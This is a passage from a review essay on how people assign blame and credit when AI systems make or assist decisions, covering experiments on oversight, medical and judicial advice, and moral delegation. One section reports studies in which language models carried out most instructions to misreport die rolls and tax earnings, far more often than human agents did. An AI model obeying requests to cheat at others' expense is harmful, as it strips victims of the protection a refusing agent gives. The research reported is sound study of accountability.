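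The jurors seemed less sensitive to money than one might expect. In a final round, the researchers explained legal rules under which one percentage point of fault could decide whether the victim got paid or how much the company owed, and displayed the amounts as participants typed. Only 10 of 258 allocations crossed the critical line, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without such a line. (Several of those who crossed it gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money.)

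### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less when blame is expressed as the human's share of the total for both parties. Henry's share was 36% when he asked only for money in the first study and 65% when he ordered the hacking. Observers in the loan studies gave the human employee 64% or 65%. They did not know who had chosen what, and they seem to have assumed that the AI did as it was told. If the audit had found that the AI had developed its own discriminatory rule, the human's share would probably have been much lower.

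Henry is also a customer who asked a product for help. Nobody expects him to inspect its plans, whereas applicants depend on a loan officer to do her job. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people consider these workplace roles when they judge a team. An insurance reviewer's role is more like the loan officer's than Henry's, so the AI will probably shield him from less blame than the bank story implies. The blame his manager gets depends more on her instructions. If the AI picks its own bad reasons for refusing claims, it may get much of the blame, but if she told it to refuse more claims, people may judge her as they judged Henry when he gave the order.

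People also disagree about whether blaming an AI makes sense. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants. How unfair or harmful an algorithm's decision was affected how much participants blamed its designers and users, but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the machine. Blame for the machine depended on whether participants thought blaming it was a suitable response. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference.

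An average score for an AI may therefore combine two groups, one that treats it roughly like a person and one that treats it like a device. The clearest sign of this is the mock jury, in which nearly two thirds of members never assigned the AI any fault and a few assigned it most or all. If there are two such groups, a middling average doesn't show that most people see AI as halfway between a person and a device.

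None of these experiments let victims take money from the AI or its developer, as Zurich receivers could from a delegate. Feier and colleagues used real money but let people adjust only the delegator's pay, and the other experiments asked for opinions. People who say they blame the AI might still punish the manager if she were the only one with anything to lose. The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a machine caused but find no suitable target. As a possible example, Feier and colleagues mention that after a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident.

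### Who gets credit for AI-assisted work?

Most of this research focuses on blame, but people also use AI to do good work and want credit for it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that these people earn less credit when the result is good, yet remain just as open to blame when it is bad. Danaher, a co-author, quotes the core of the argument on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions*. A person can deserve blame through carelessness alone, but deserving credit takes some effort or talent. Generative AI reduces the effort and talent a task requires without reducing the duty to take care.

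*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public agrees with this argument about what people deserve. It surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about a story in which Robin skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand, produced it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or produced it with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

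These are the changes in Robin's ratings compared with writing by hand:

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries but didn't significantly reduce the blame in any. In Britain it increased the blame, which goes beyond what the theory predicted. A programming error spoiled the handwritten versions in Singapore, so that sample allows a comparison only between the two models. This is fairly strong support for the asymmetry, because the samples were large and came from different cultures, and the theory came first. But the tests against writing by hand were not among the preregistered predictions,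 which concerned the two types of model.

Personalisation restored most of the credit. Robin got 14 to 18 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one in Britain, the United States and Singapore, while the difference in China was small enough to be due to chance. Some participants explained that the personalised post still came from Robin's own work. People therefore seem willing to give credit for effort made years earlier, which could matter to an insurance manager whose AI agent learned from her past decisions.

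The participants rated only Robin, so the lost credit could have gone to the AI, its developer, the writers whose work trained it, or nobody. In the game about rewards for delegation, the credit a dictator lost went to her human delegate. Longin and colleagues found that AI assistants that take an active part get more credit than blame, which suggests that an AI can receive credit too.

The results are harder to reconcile with the puzzle experiment, where deciders who relied successfully on the algorithm got at least as much reward as those who used their own answers. Effort could explain the difference. Everyone in that experiment worked through the puzzles before deciding whose answers would count, so using the algorithm saved no work. In contrast, Robin's language model did most of the writing, and several participants cited this as their reason for giving Robin little credit.

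## What happens to the human who is asked to oversee an AI?

A person who oversees an AI has to catch its mistakes, often with little time and no say in how the system works, and may get the blame for any they miss. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had only limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

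### Air France flight 447

One of Elish's cases is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The computers on an Airbus A330 normally overrule any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when it flies too slowly with its nose too high. On this flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so the pilots had to take over in a mode without the usual protections. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots watch the systems more than they fly the plane.

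One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down. But the nose had risen so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped sounding the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At one point, one pilot was pushing his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither knew what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

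French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensors' icing problem and begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. A typical CNN report mentioned this only in its second half.

Elish thinks the rules of aviation encourage this kind of blame. American regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Regulators also consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that hands over the plane at a terrible moment can therefore meet its standard, which leaves the human as the only part that can have failed. (Elish isn't arguing against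 automation, and she says it has made flying much safer.)

AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeal court shifted blame from the pilots to the two companies in May 2026, convicting both and calling them "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, but the appeal court's presiding judge said it had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Both plan to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026), so legal responsibility is still unsettled 17 years after the crash.

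This ruling is compatible with Elish's argument, which is about public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the error to the manufacturer's software. This may be why the technicians largely escaped blame.

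### Knowledge and causal influence

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies two of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and causal influence, to human overseers. Someone who supervises a delivery drone, for example, should understand why it is about to crash and how to prevent that, and should be able to affect what happens.

The Air France pilots met the second condition, since they put the plane into the stall and could in theory have recovered from it, but they lacked a clear picture of what was happening. An overseer can lack both control and a clear picture. The insurance reviewer with 72 seconds for each claim can't read the policies, so he doesn't know which refusals are wrong. Suppose the company also replaces his veto with a button that sends a doubtful refusal back to the AI agent, which nearly always refuses again. His name is still on every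 claim, and the company can truthfully say that a human reviews them all.

A person asked to oversee an AI may be blamed for its failures. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) report in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people seem to hold the driver primarily responsible when a partly automated car crashes. That is harsh, because drivers struggle to take over at a moment's notice.

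### A drone with one available action

Overseers may not feel as responsible as others think they are. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. An alarm signalled participants to take over, and the screen then showed six possible actions. They had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

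A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or only one to choose from throughout the experiment. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that every participant would experience at least one. They then asked participants who was responsible.

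Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they understood less and had less influence over the crash, as one would expect if the two conditions shape how responsible people feel. It made no significant difference whether participants had two, four or six actions. Nor did the groups differ in how responsible they held the AI's developer, so the one-action group's lost responsibility didn't visibly move there. (Ratings of the AI did differ between the one-action and six-action groups, although the paper's abstract describes them as unchanged.)

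The one-action group also made the most accurate choices in the first nine flights, since their only available action was the correct one. More surprisingly, participants with two actions were not significantly more accurate than those with six. The AI removed the worst actions first, so it may mostly have removed actions that people wouldn't have chosen anyway.

These results pose a dilemma for designers of human oversight. Limiting the overseer's options made the drone safer only when it left no real choice, and the overseer then felt less responsible. If the human is there so that somebody is responsible, the safest design defeats that purpose. The human also adds little to safety under that design, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should still require one. They suggest removing bad options while leaving the overseer a meaningful decision. In their experiment, this compromise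 preserved the feeling of responsibility but did not measurably improve accuracy.

A designer could also abuse the compromise by offering token choices that don't affect the outcome. Faas and colleagues say that oversight based on such "pseudo-choices" is ineffective and shouldn't satisfy legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act. They think their findings support this view, because participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

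On the tenth flight, no action could save the drone. Participants with six actions therefore had no more control over the crash than participants with one, but they felt more responsible for it. Apparently, seeming to have a choice was enough to increase their sense of responsibility. A company that wants its overseers to accept the blame could exploit this by giving them more options that have no effect.

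However, participants with more actions to choose from had also made more mistakes in the earlier flights. Some may have felt responsible for the last crash because they had already caused others, whereas the one-action group had almost no way to crash the drone in those flights. Separating the effect of having choices from the effect of having used them badly would require an experiment in which all groups had the same record.

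Even the one-action group had a limited veto, since its members could reject the only action offered. They did so in about 3% of decisions. Rejection was pointless because the emergency required some action, and Faas and colleagues suspect that this is why people in every group rarely chose it. The insurance reviewer's original veto is more useful, because blocking a wrongful refusal can get the customer her money.

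### Judges who follow or ignore an algorithm

Legal scholars have worried that overseers will defer to algorithms for fear of blame. Surden gives the example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high computer-generated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored. A judge who adopts the recommendation can always cite it in her defence.

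Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this prediction on representative samples of Americans. In every version of their story, a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison, and the driver later kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge first gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge follows, or prison, which the judge ignores.

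The analysis of the first experiment included 2,765 people. They blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the scale. Ignoring the algorithm increased the judge's blame by about 6% of the scale. The source of the advice made no significant difference. People also assigned some blame to the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, both increases in the judge's blame were smaller and not statistically significant.

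Both parts of the prediction therefore failed, since following the algorithm did not protect the judge and ignoring it brought no extra punishment. The small increases deserve little weight because they were indistinguishable from noise on the second attempt. Ozer and colleagues also found no effect on whether people would vote for the judge.

But these averages combine people with different attitudes to experts. When the judge ignored the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. Sceptics seemed to consider the judge's independence reasonable. When the judge followed the algorithm, people who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame. Several commented that judges are there to use their judgment. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this attitude accounted for about 66% of the effect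 of following the algorithm, but the effect was too small to detect reliably, and they warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the MIT scenarios, in which an AI's advice reduced the responsibility people assigned to a human decision-maker. Those scenarios suggested racial bias, and people may find it easier to see software as the source of such bias than as the source of a judge's decision to release a dangerous driver.

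### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

In experiments about medical decisions, people judge doctors more harshly for overriding an AI, at least in some situations. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

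Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because courts there rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Higher ratings mean that participants considered the doctor's decision more reasonable:

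| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups considered it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice than to accept it when the AI advised the standard dose. But a doctor who rejects that advice also departs from normal medical practice, so the low ratings don't show how much the AI mattered. The other two rows help separate these effects, because a doctor who rejects an unusual dose gives the normal one. That ought to be a good defence, yet participants didn't consider rejecting the advice clearly more reasonable than following it.

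One can estimate the effect of following the AI by averaging over the dose, and vice versa. Among Americans, following the AI added 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 in 2023, while giving the standard dose added 0.7 in 2020 and 0.3 in 2023. German adults cared somewhat more about the dose than about the AI, while German doctors cared more about the AI.

Tacconelli and colleagues say that their American results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern is similar, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept an AI's advice would grow as more doctors used such systems. The smaller penalty suggests the opposite, but the comparison is less certain because the two studies recruited participants through different survey companies.

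Radiologists face a slightly different problem, because an AI can point to a specific abnormality that they then dismiss. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a version that didn't mention an AI or one of four that did. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without an AI.

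A radiologist who ignores an AI may be more exposed to blame than a judge who ignores an algorithm. Once jurors know that a patient's brain was bleeding and that the AI had flagged the scan, the radiologist's mistake can look like missing something visible on it. A judge's risk score gives only the odds that a driver will offend again, and nobody could have foreseen a later accident just by looking at the driver.

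The order in which the radiologist works also seems to affect how jurors judge him. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. In one version, the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, he read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. He wrongly found no bleeding each time. Nearly 75% of jurors said he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice. His mistake and the AI's warning were the same in both versions, so the jurors were evidently judging how carefully he had reached his opinion. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint on the follow-up, notes that an earlier experiment found signs that jurors also judged radiologists less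 harshly if they knew the AI's error rates.

### When the outcome is good

Experiments on judges and doctors nearly always involve a harmful outcome, partly because a malpractice case needs an injured patient. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) gives some idea of what happens after a success. In its experiment, a principal left a risky investment to an agent, who could decide alone or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent. Some principals did this before learning the outcome of the investment and others afterwards, so the researchers could test for outcome bias.

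Principals showed a significant bias toward judging a decision by its result, whether the agent or the algorithm had made it. Agents didn't seem to adapt to this. They relied on the algorithm about as much, and took about as much risk, whether principals would evaluate them before or after the outcome was known. But these agents chose whether to use an algorithm, whereas an overseer receives its recommendation and has to decide whether to overrule it.

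The evidence so far fits into a table with one notable gap:

| Overseer's choice | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | Judges get about as much blame as for deciding alone, or slightly more. Doctors seem more reasonable than if they had rejected standard advice. | Little evidence, all of it about people who chose to use an algorithm. Investment agents did better when the result was good. In the puzzle experiment, deciders who used the algorithm got at least as much reward as those who used their own answers. |
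| Overrides the AI | Judges get about as much blame as for following it. Doctors seem least reasonable when the AI had advised standard care. Radiologists may fare worse than if they had had no AI. | No direct evidence found. |

The empty cell is the case in which the AI is wrong and the human corrects it, which is why companies have overseers. Earlier experiments on delegation found that credit goes mainly to whoever makes the final choice, so an overseer who visibly prevents a disaster might get a lot of it. But many successful corrections are invisible. When the insurance reviewer blocks a wrongful refusal, the customer receives her money and may never learn that the AI would have refused her claim. Similarly, a healthy patient may go home without knowing that a radiologist dismissed a false alarm.

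### What a cautious overseer would do

A lack of credit can change an overseer's decisions. Suppose he expects three units of blame if he wrongly overrides the AI, two if he wrongly follows it, and no credit for being right. If *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong in a particular case, his expected blame is 3 × (1 − *p*) for overriding and 2 × *p* for following. Overriding has the lower expected blame only if *p* is above 60%. If he thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong, he minimizes his expected blame by approving a decision he believes is probably a mistake.

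One unit of credit for each correct override would lower that threshold to 50%, where the overseer's own interest matches the most accurate choice, assuming both kinds of error do equal harm. Without evidence on how much credit people give, nobody can say how large the distortion is in practice.

The threshold also depends on the job. If the judges in Ozer and colleagues' experiments are typical, a judge gets about the same blame for following an algorithm as for overriding it, and so has no reason to defer to it to avoid blame. A doctor whose AI recommends standard treatment has a stronger incentive to agree. Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors' opinions matter only if harm occurs, so a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice would injure the patient may still be safer rejecting it.

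Agreeing with the AI isn't completely safe either, since people may think the overseer has stopped doing the job. The best protection against blame is probably to agree with the AI where possible while leaving evidence of an independent opinion. An overseer could record his own view before seeing the recommendation, as the radiologist did when he read the scan twice, and note his reasons whenever he disagrees. That would probably improve both the decisions and the overseer's defence, but it takes time that the insurance reviewer doesn't have.

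## Do people delegate to AI in order to avoid blame?

Delegators, rather than overseers, usually choose whether to hand a decision to an AI. They may be punished less if they do, but that doesn't show that they delegate to avoid punishment.

An insurance manager who lets an AI agent refuse claims could have any of three motives besides saving money. She may expect customers and her boss to punish her less. She may expect to feel less guilty, even if nobody learns who refused the claims. Or she may prefer not to know what the agent will do. If she only tells it to keep costs down, she never has to decide to refuse a claim for a flooded kitchen, and she can keep believing that customers are treated fairly. Economists call this convenient ambiguity "moral wiggle room".

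All three motives lead to more delegation, so counting how often people delegate can't separate them. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time:

| Motive | What to vary | What would reveal the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping punishment | Whether anyone can punish the delegator | More delegation when someone can |
| Feeling less guilty | Whether the delegate seems able to share responsibility, when nobody can punish and the result is known | More delegation to an agent than to a simple tool |
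| Staying uncertain | Whether the delegator can see in advance what the delegate will do | More delegation, or greedier instructions, when she can't |

An experiment on whether people delegate to AI to avoid blame also needs to offer a human delegate who is as good at the task as the AI. Otherwise people may pick the AI because they think it will do better. Wanting to avoid blame from others overlaps with wanting to avoid blaming oneself, since a manager who doesn't know what her agent is doing has an excuse for both her critics and herself.

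### Hiring somebody else to be selfish

Some of the evidence on guilt comes from studies of delegation to people. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing, even though the agents had no direct incentive to favour the principals. A principal who hires repeatedly can presumably keep choosing agents who share little, and so get a selfish result without asking for one.

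Recipients in a dictator game can't punish the dictator, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain why people delegate. Guilt and uncertainty are still possible explanations, because a principal who hires an agent doesn't make the selfish choice personally and doesn't know for certain that the agent will make it.

A comparison between people who delegate and people who keep the decision mixes the effect of delegating with differences in character. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could keep the decision or pass it to an agent, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did. The greediest people may have wanted to decide for themselves. Hamman and colleagues partly avoided this selection problem by also running the game without an option to delegate.

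*Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016) studied delegated lying among 204 people in Jena. Two senders knew which of five boxes held money and advised a receiver which one to open. Sometimes the senders' prize of €8 each was in a different box from the receiver's €4, so the senders would earn nothing if they gave honest advice and the receiver followed it. Each sender wrote a message and chose whether to send it or the other sender's. When honest advice could cost them their prize, 31% chose the other sender's message, compared with 10% when it couldn't.

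Senders whose own message was honest were the keenest to delegate. When honesty was costly, 47% of them did, compared with 27% of those who had written a lie. About four in five messages in that situation were lies, so an honest sender who delegated would probably profit from somebody else's. (The gap between honest and lying senders appeared only over the course of the four rounds, which suggests that some people had to learn this.)

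The receivers couldn't punish anyone. In an earlier experiment by Erat, which Kandul and Kirchkamp extended, receivers didn't know who had sent the message, and roughly 30% of senders still delegated. This is fairly good evidence that people delegate to protect their view of themselves, though delegating may not protect it completely. Kandul and Kirchkamp expected senders who delegated to share less money afterwards than those who lied directly, because they would have less guilt to make up for. Instead, those who delegated shared more. Either they still felt guilty or kinder people were more likely to delegate.

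### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the uncertainty motive with machines. It describes 13 experiments, most based on a well-known test of honesty. Participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while ten reported sixes earned 60.

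In the first study, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or instructed a machine to report for them. One group gave the machine rules, stating what it should report for each of the six possible rolls. Another group picked one of three sets of training examples, which showed honest reports, occasional cheating or only sixes. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

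| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same figures among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 after every 1 has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. Their real-world example is ride-sharing algorithms that were set to maximise profit and urged drivers to relocate to create artificial price surges.

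Deniability can't fully explain the dishonesty, because giving the AI rules offers almost no deniability, yet honesty still fell by 20 percentage points. The researchers hadn't expected this. It may be easier to plan a lie about a die roll that hasn't happened than to misreport one that has.

Participants didn't seek out deniability. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate if they could instruct the machine with examples or goals, but about half delegated, whichever method was offered. The method did affect what people asked the machine to do. A manager at an insurer may delegate refusals for ordinary reasons, then find that a vague goal lets her ask for something she would never have written down as a rule.

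When an algorithm is trained on several people's decisions, it can also be hard to see any one person's part in the result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants' decisions helped to train an algorithm. Participants chose more selfishly when the training data came from several people and each person's choices had less influence on what the algorithm did.

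Köbis and colleagues next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. A later version replaced the dice with earnings that participants had to declare for a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. People wanted machines to declare 83% of the earnings and humans 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. The large increases in cheating therefore seem to come more from vague ways of giving instructions than from delegating to a machine.

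Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more for obeying. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Warnings reduced compliance, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones may respond quite differently, but there seems to be no published repeat of the test on newer models.

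A human delegate who refuses to cheat protects the victims even if the delegator has no conscience. An obedient machine removes that protection, so the same request does more harm. Some delegators may value this obedience. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. They can't have been trying to stay uncertain about how the agent would behave, since its past reports showed them.

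### Paying in time to involve ChatGPT

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, describes a dictator game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% did it anyway. Those who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less.

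A control condition replaced ChatGPT with a plain computer program under the same rules. If people only wanted more distance from the recipient, the program should have worked just as well. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that many people see AI as able to take on moral responsibility, and that involving it makes acting selfishly feel less bad.

This fits the guilt motive better than the other two, because ChatGPT's job was to carry out the transfer, which left little to be uncertain about. The participants who involved ChatGPT were not a random group, but the one known difference between them and the other participants makes the result more convincing. Prosocial people, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the group that used it would be expected to give more.

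Participants who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. They may have believed this beforehand, or come to believe it afterward because it excused what they had done. Curiosity about the chatbot could also explain part of the 35%, since a plain program is less interesting, but it wouldn't explain why curious people gave less.

Another dictator game produced contrary evidence. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), people made a joint decision with either another person or a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant difference to their choices. But participants were assigned their partner, and people who deliberately involve an AI may be the ones who find it easiest to blame the AI.

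### Leaving a hard choice to an AI

People can also want to avoid a decision even when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 people chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The donations were real, and the participants' own pay was the same either way. They could decide themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant.

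In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Delegators never learned which donation the AI or person had chosen. Participants knew as little about the human delegate as about the AI, though the AI's opacity may still have mattered.

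On a five-point scale, people who delegated reported feeling 0.76 points less responsible than people who decided for themselves, and the drop was 0.24 points larger when they delegated to an AI. People who found the decision very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy. These findings suggest that people delegated to relieve themselves of a burden.

In the first experiment, 44% of participants who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, 4% said the human would make a better decision and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility, though these percentages are rough because only 27 people chose the human. On the face of it, people used the human to avoid responsibility and the AI to get a better decision.

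Hüholt and Szech think that people's belief that the AI will give a better answer is partly an excuse. In their second experiment, some choices were hypothetical and others could lead to a real donation. Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Among people who could delegate to the AI, real stakes also raised ratings of its ability to make moral decisions, from 2.63 to 2.81 out of 5. Ratings of AI didn't change among people who could delegate only to a person. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the situation must have affected what people believed.

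Self-deception is a reasonable interpretation, but the shift was small. Even the higher average was below the middle of the scale, so most people hadn't convinced themselves to put much faith in AI. The stakes could also have changed people's views without self-deception, since someone may be happy to let a random stranger decide about an imaginary donation but want a more expert decision-maker when a child's health depends on it. The AI had learned from participants who made the choice themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to choose better than they did, but Hüholt and Szech had not told the participants this.

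Neither explanation involves punishment. Nobody could fine the participants for choosing badly, and the children would never know who they were.

### Delegating because it pays

People also keep delegating when it earns them more. RC Trust (2026), a research centre that studies trust in AI, reports early results from experiments by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis that are planned to involve 3,200 participants. Participants make decisions themselves, must delegate, or choose whether to delegate. They control their AI agent by setting its rules or goal, picking its training data or writing its instructions.

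Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game. This is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT experiment, although setting a general policy for an agent differs from asking one to deliver a payment. Delegating reduced cooperation in three other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In the stag hunt, working together is worthwhile only if the other player joins in. In the snowdrift game, each player would rather the other did the work, but doing it alone is better than leaving it undone.

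In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than deciding for themselves. Profit can explain this without guilt, so a rising rate of delegation isn't evidence of blame avoidance unless the experiment can rule out profit as the reason.

Delegation can even help people cooperate. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon, in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which players must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. The researchers see the agents as a commitment device, because someone who has already programmed an agent can't give in to temptation midway or stop contributing out of anger at the others. Participants had wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than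 people.

### When people avoid machines

Much of the earlier research found that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), participants hesitated to delegate to a machine when the task affected somebody else, and observers judged people who did delegate rather critically. Neither the machine's apparent usefulness nor people's trust in it explained the aversion. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reports that the aversion persists even when the decisions turn out well. The remedies tested included limiting the machine to an advisory role and making it seem more expert. Some showed promise, but none easily removed the aversion.

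Part of the conflict probably comes from the role people are in. It is easier to insist on human judgment in a story about someone else's dilemma than when the dilemma is one's own and a way out is available. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional round of layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people acting for others, while those who might lose their jobs in some conditions preferred a human to decide. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from responsibility.

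The role can't be the whole explanation, because Gogoll and Uhl's participants were real deciders too. Their task was mathematical, whereas Hüholt and Szech's donation choice had no correct answer. Others can point out that someone picked the wrong delegate for a sum, but it is much harder to prove that someone chose the wrong charity. The experiments were also years apart, and people have had time to get used to AI.

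Whether people delegate to a machine also seems to depend on what they know about it. In the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues, participants could see that the algorithm was as accurate as people, and they delegated to it about as often as other participants delegated to a person.

People seem most willing to use AI for a hard choice that is theirs to make, when there is no clear right answer and nobody is watching. They seem most reluctant when they are judging someone else's decision or are likely to be harmed by it, or when a mistake would be obvious. This pattern is a guess based on comparing experiments that differ in many ways, not a tested result.

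### Does anyone delegate to AI for fear of punishment?

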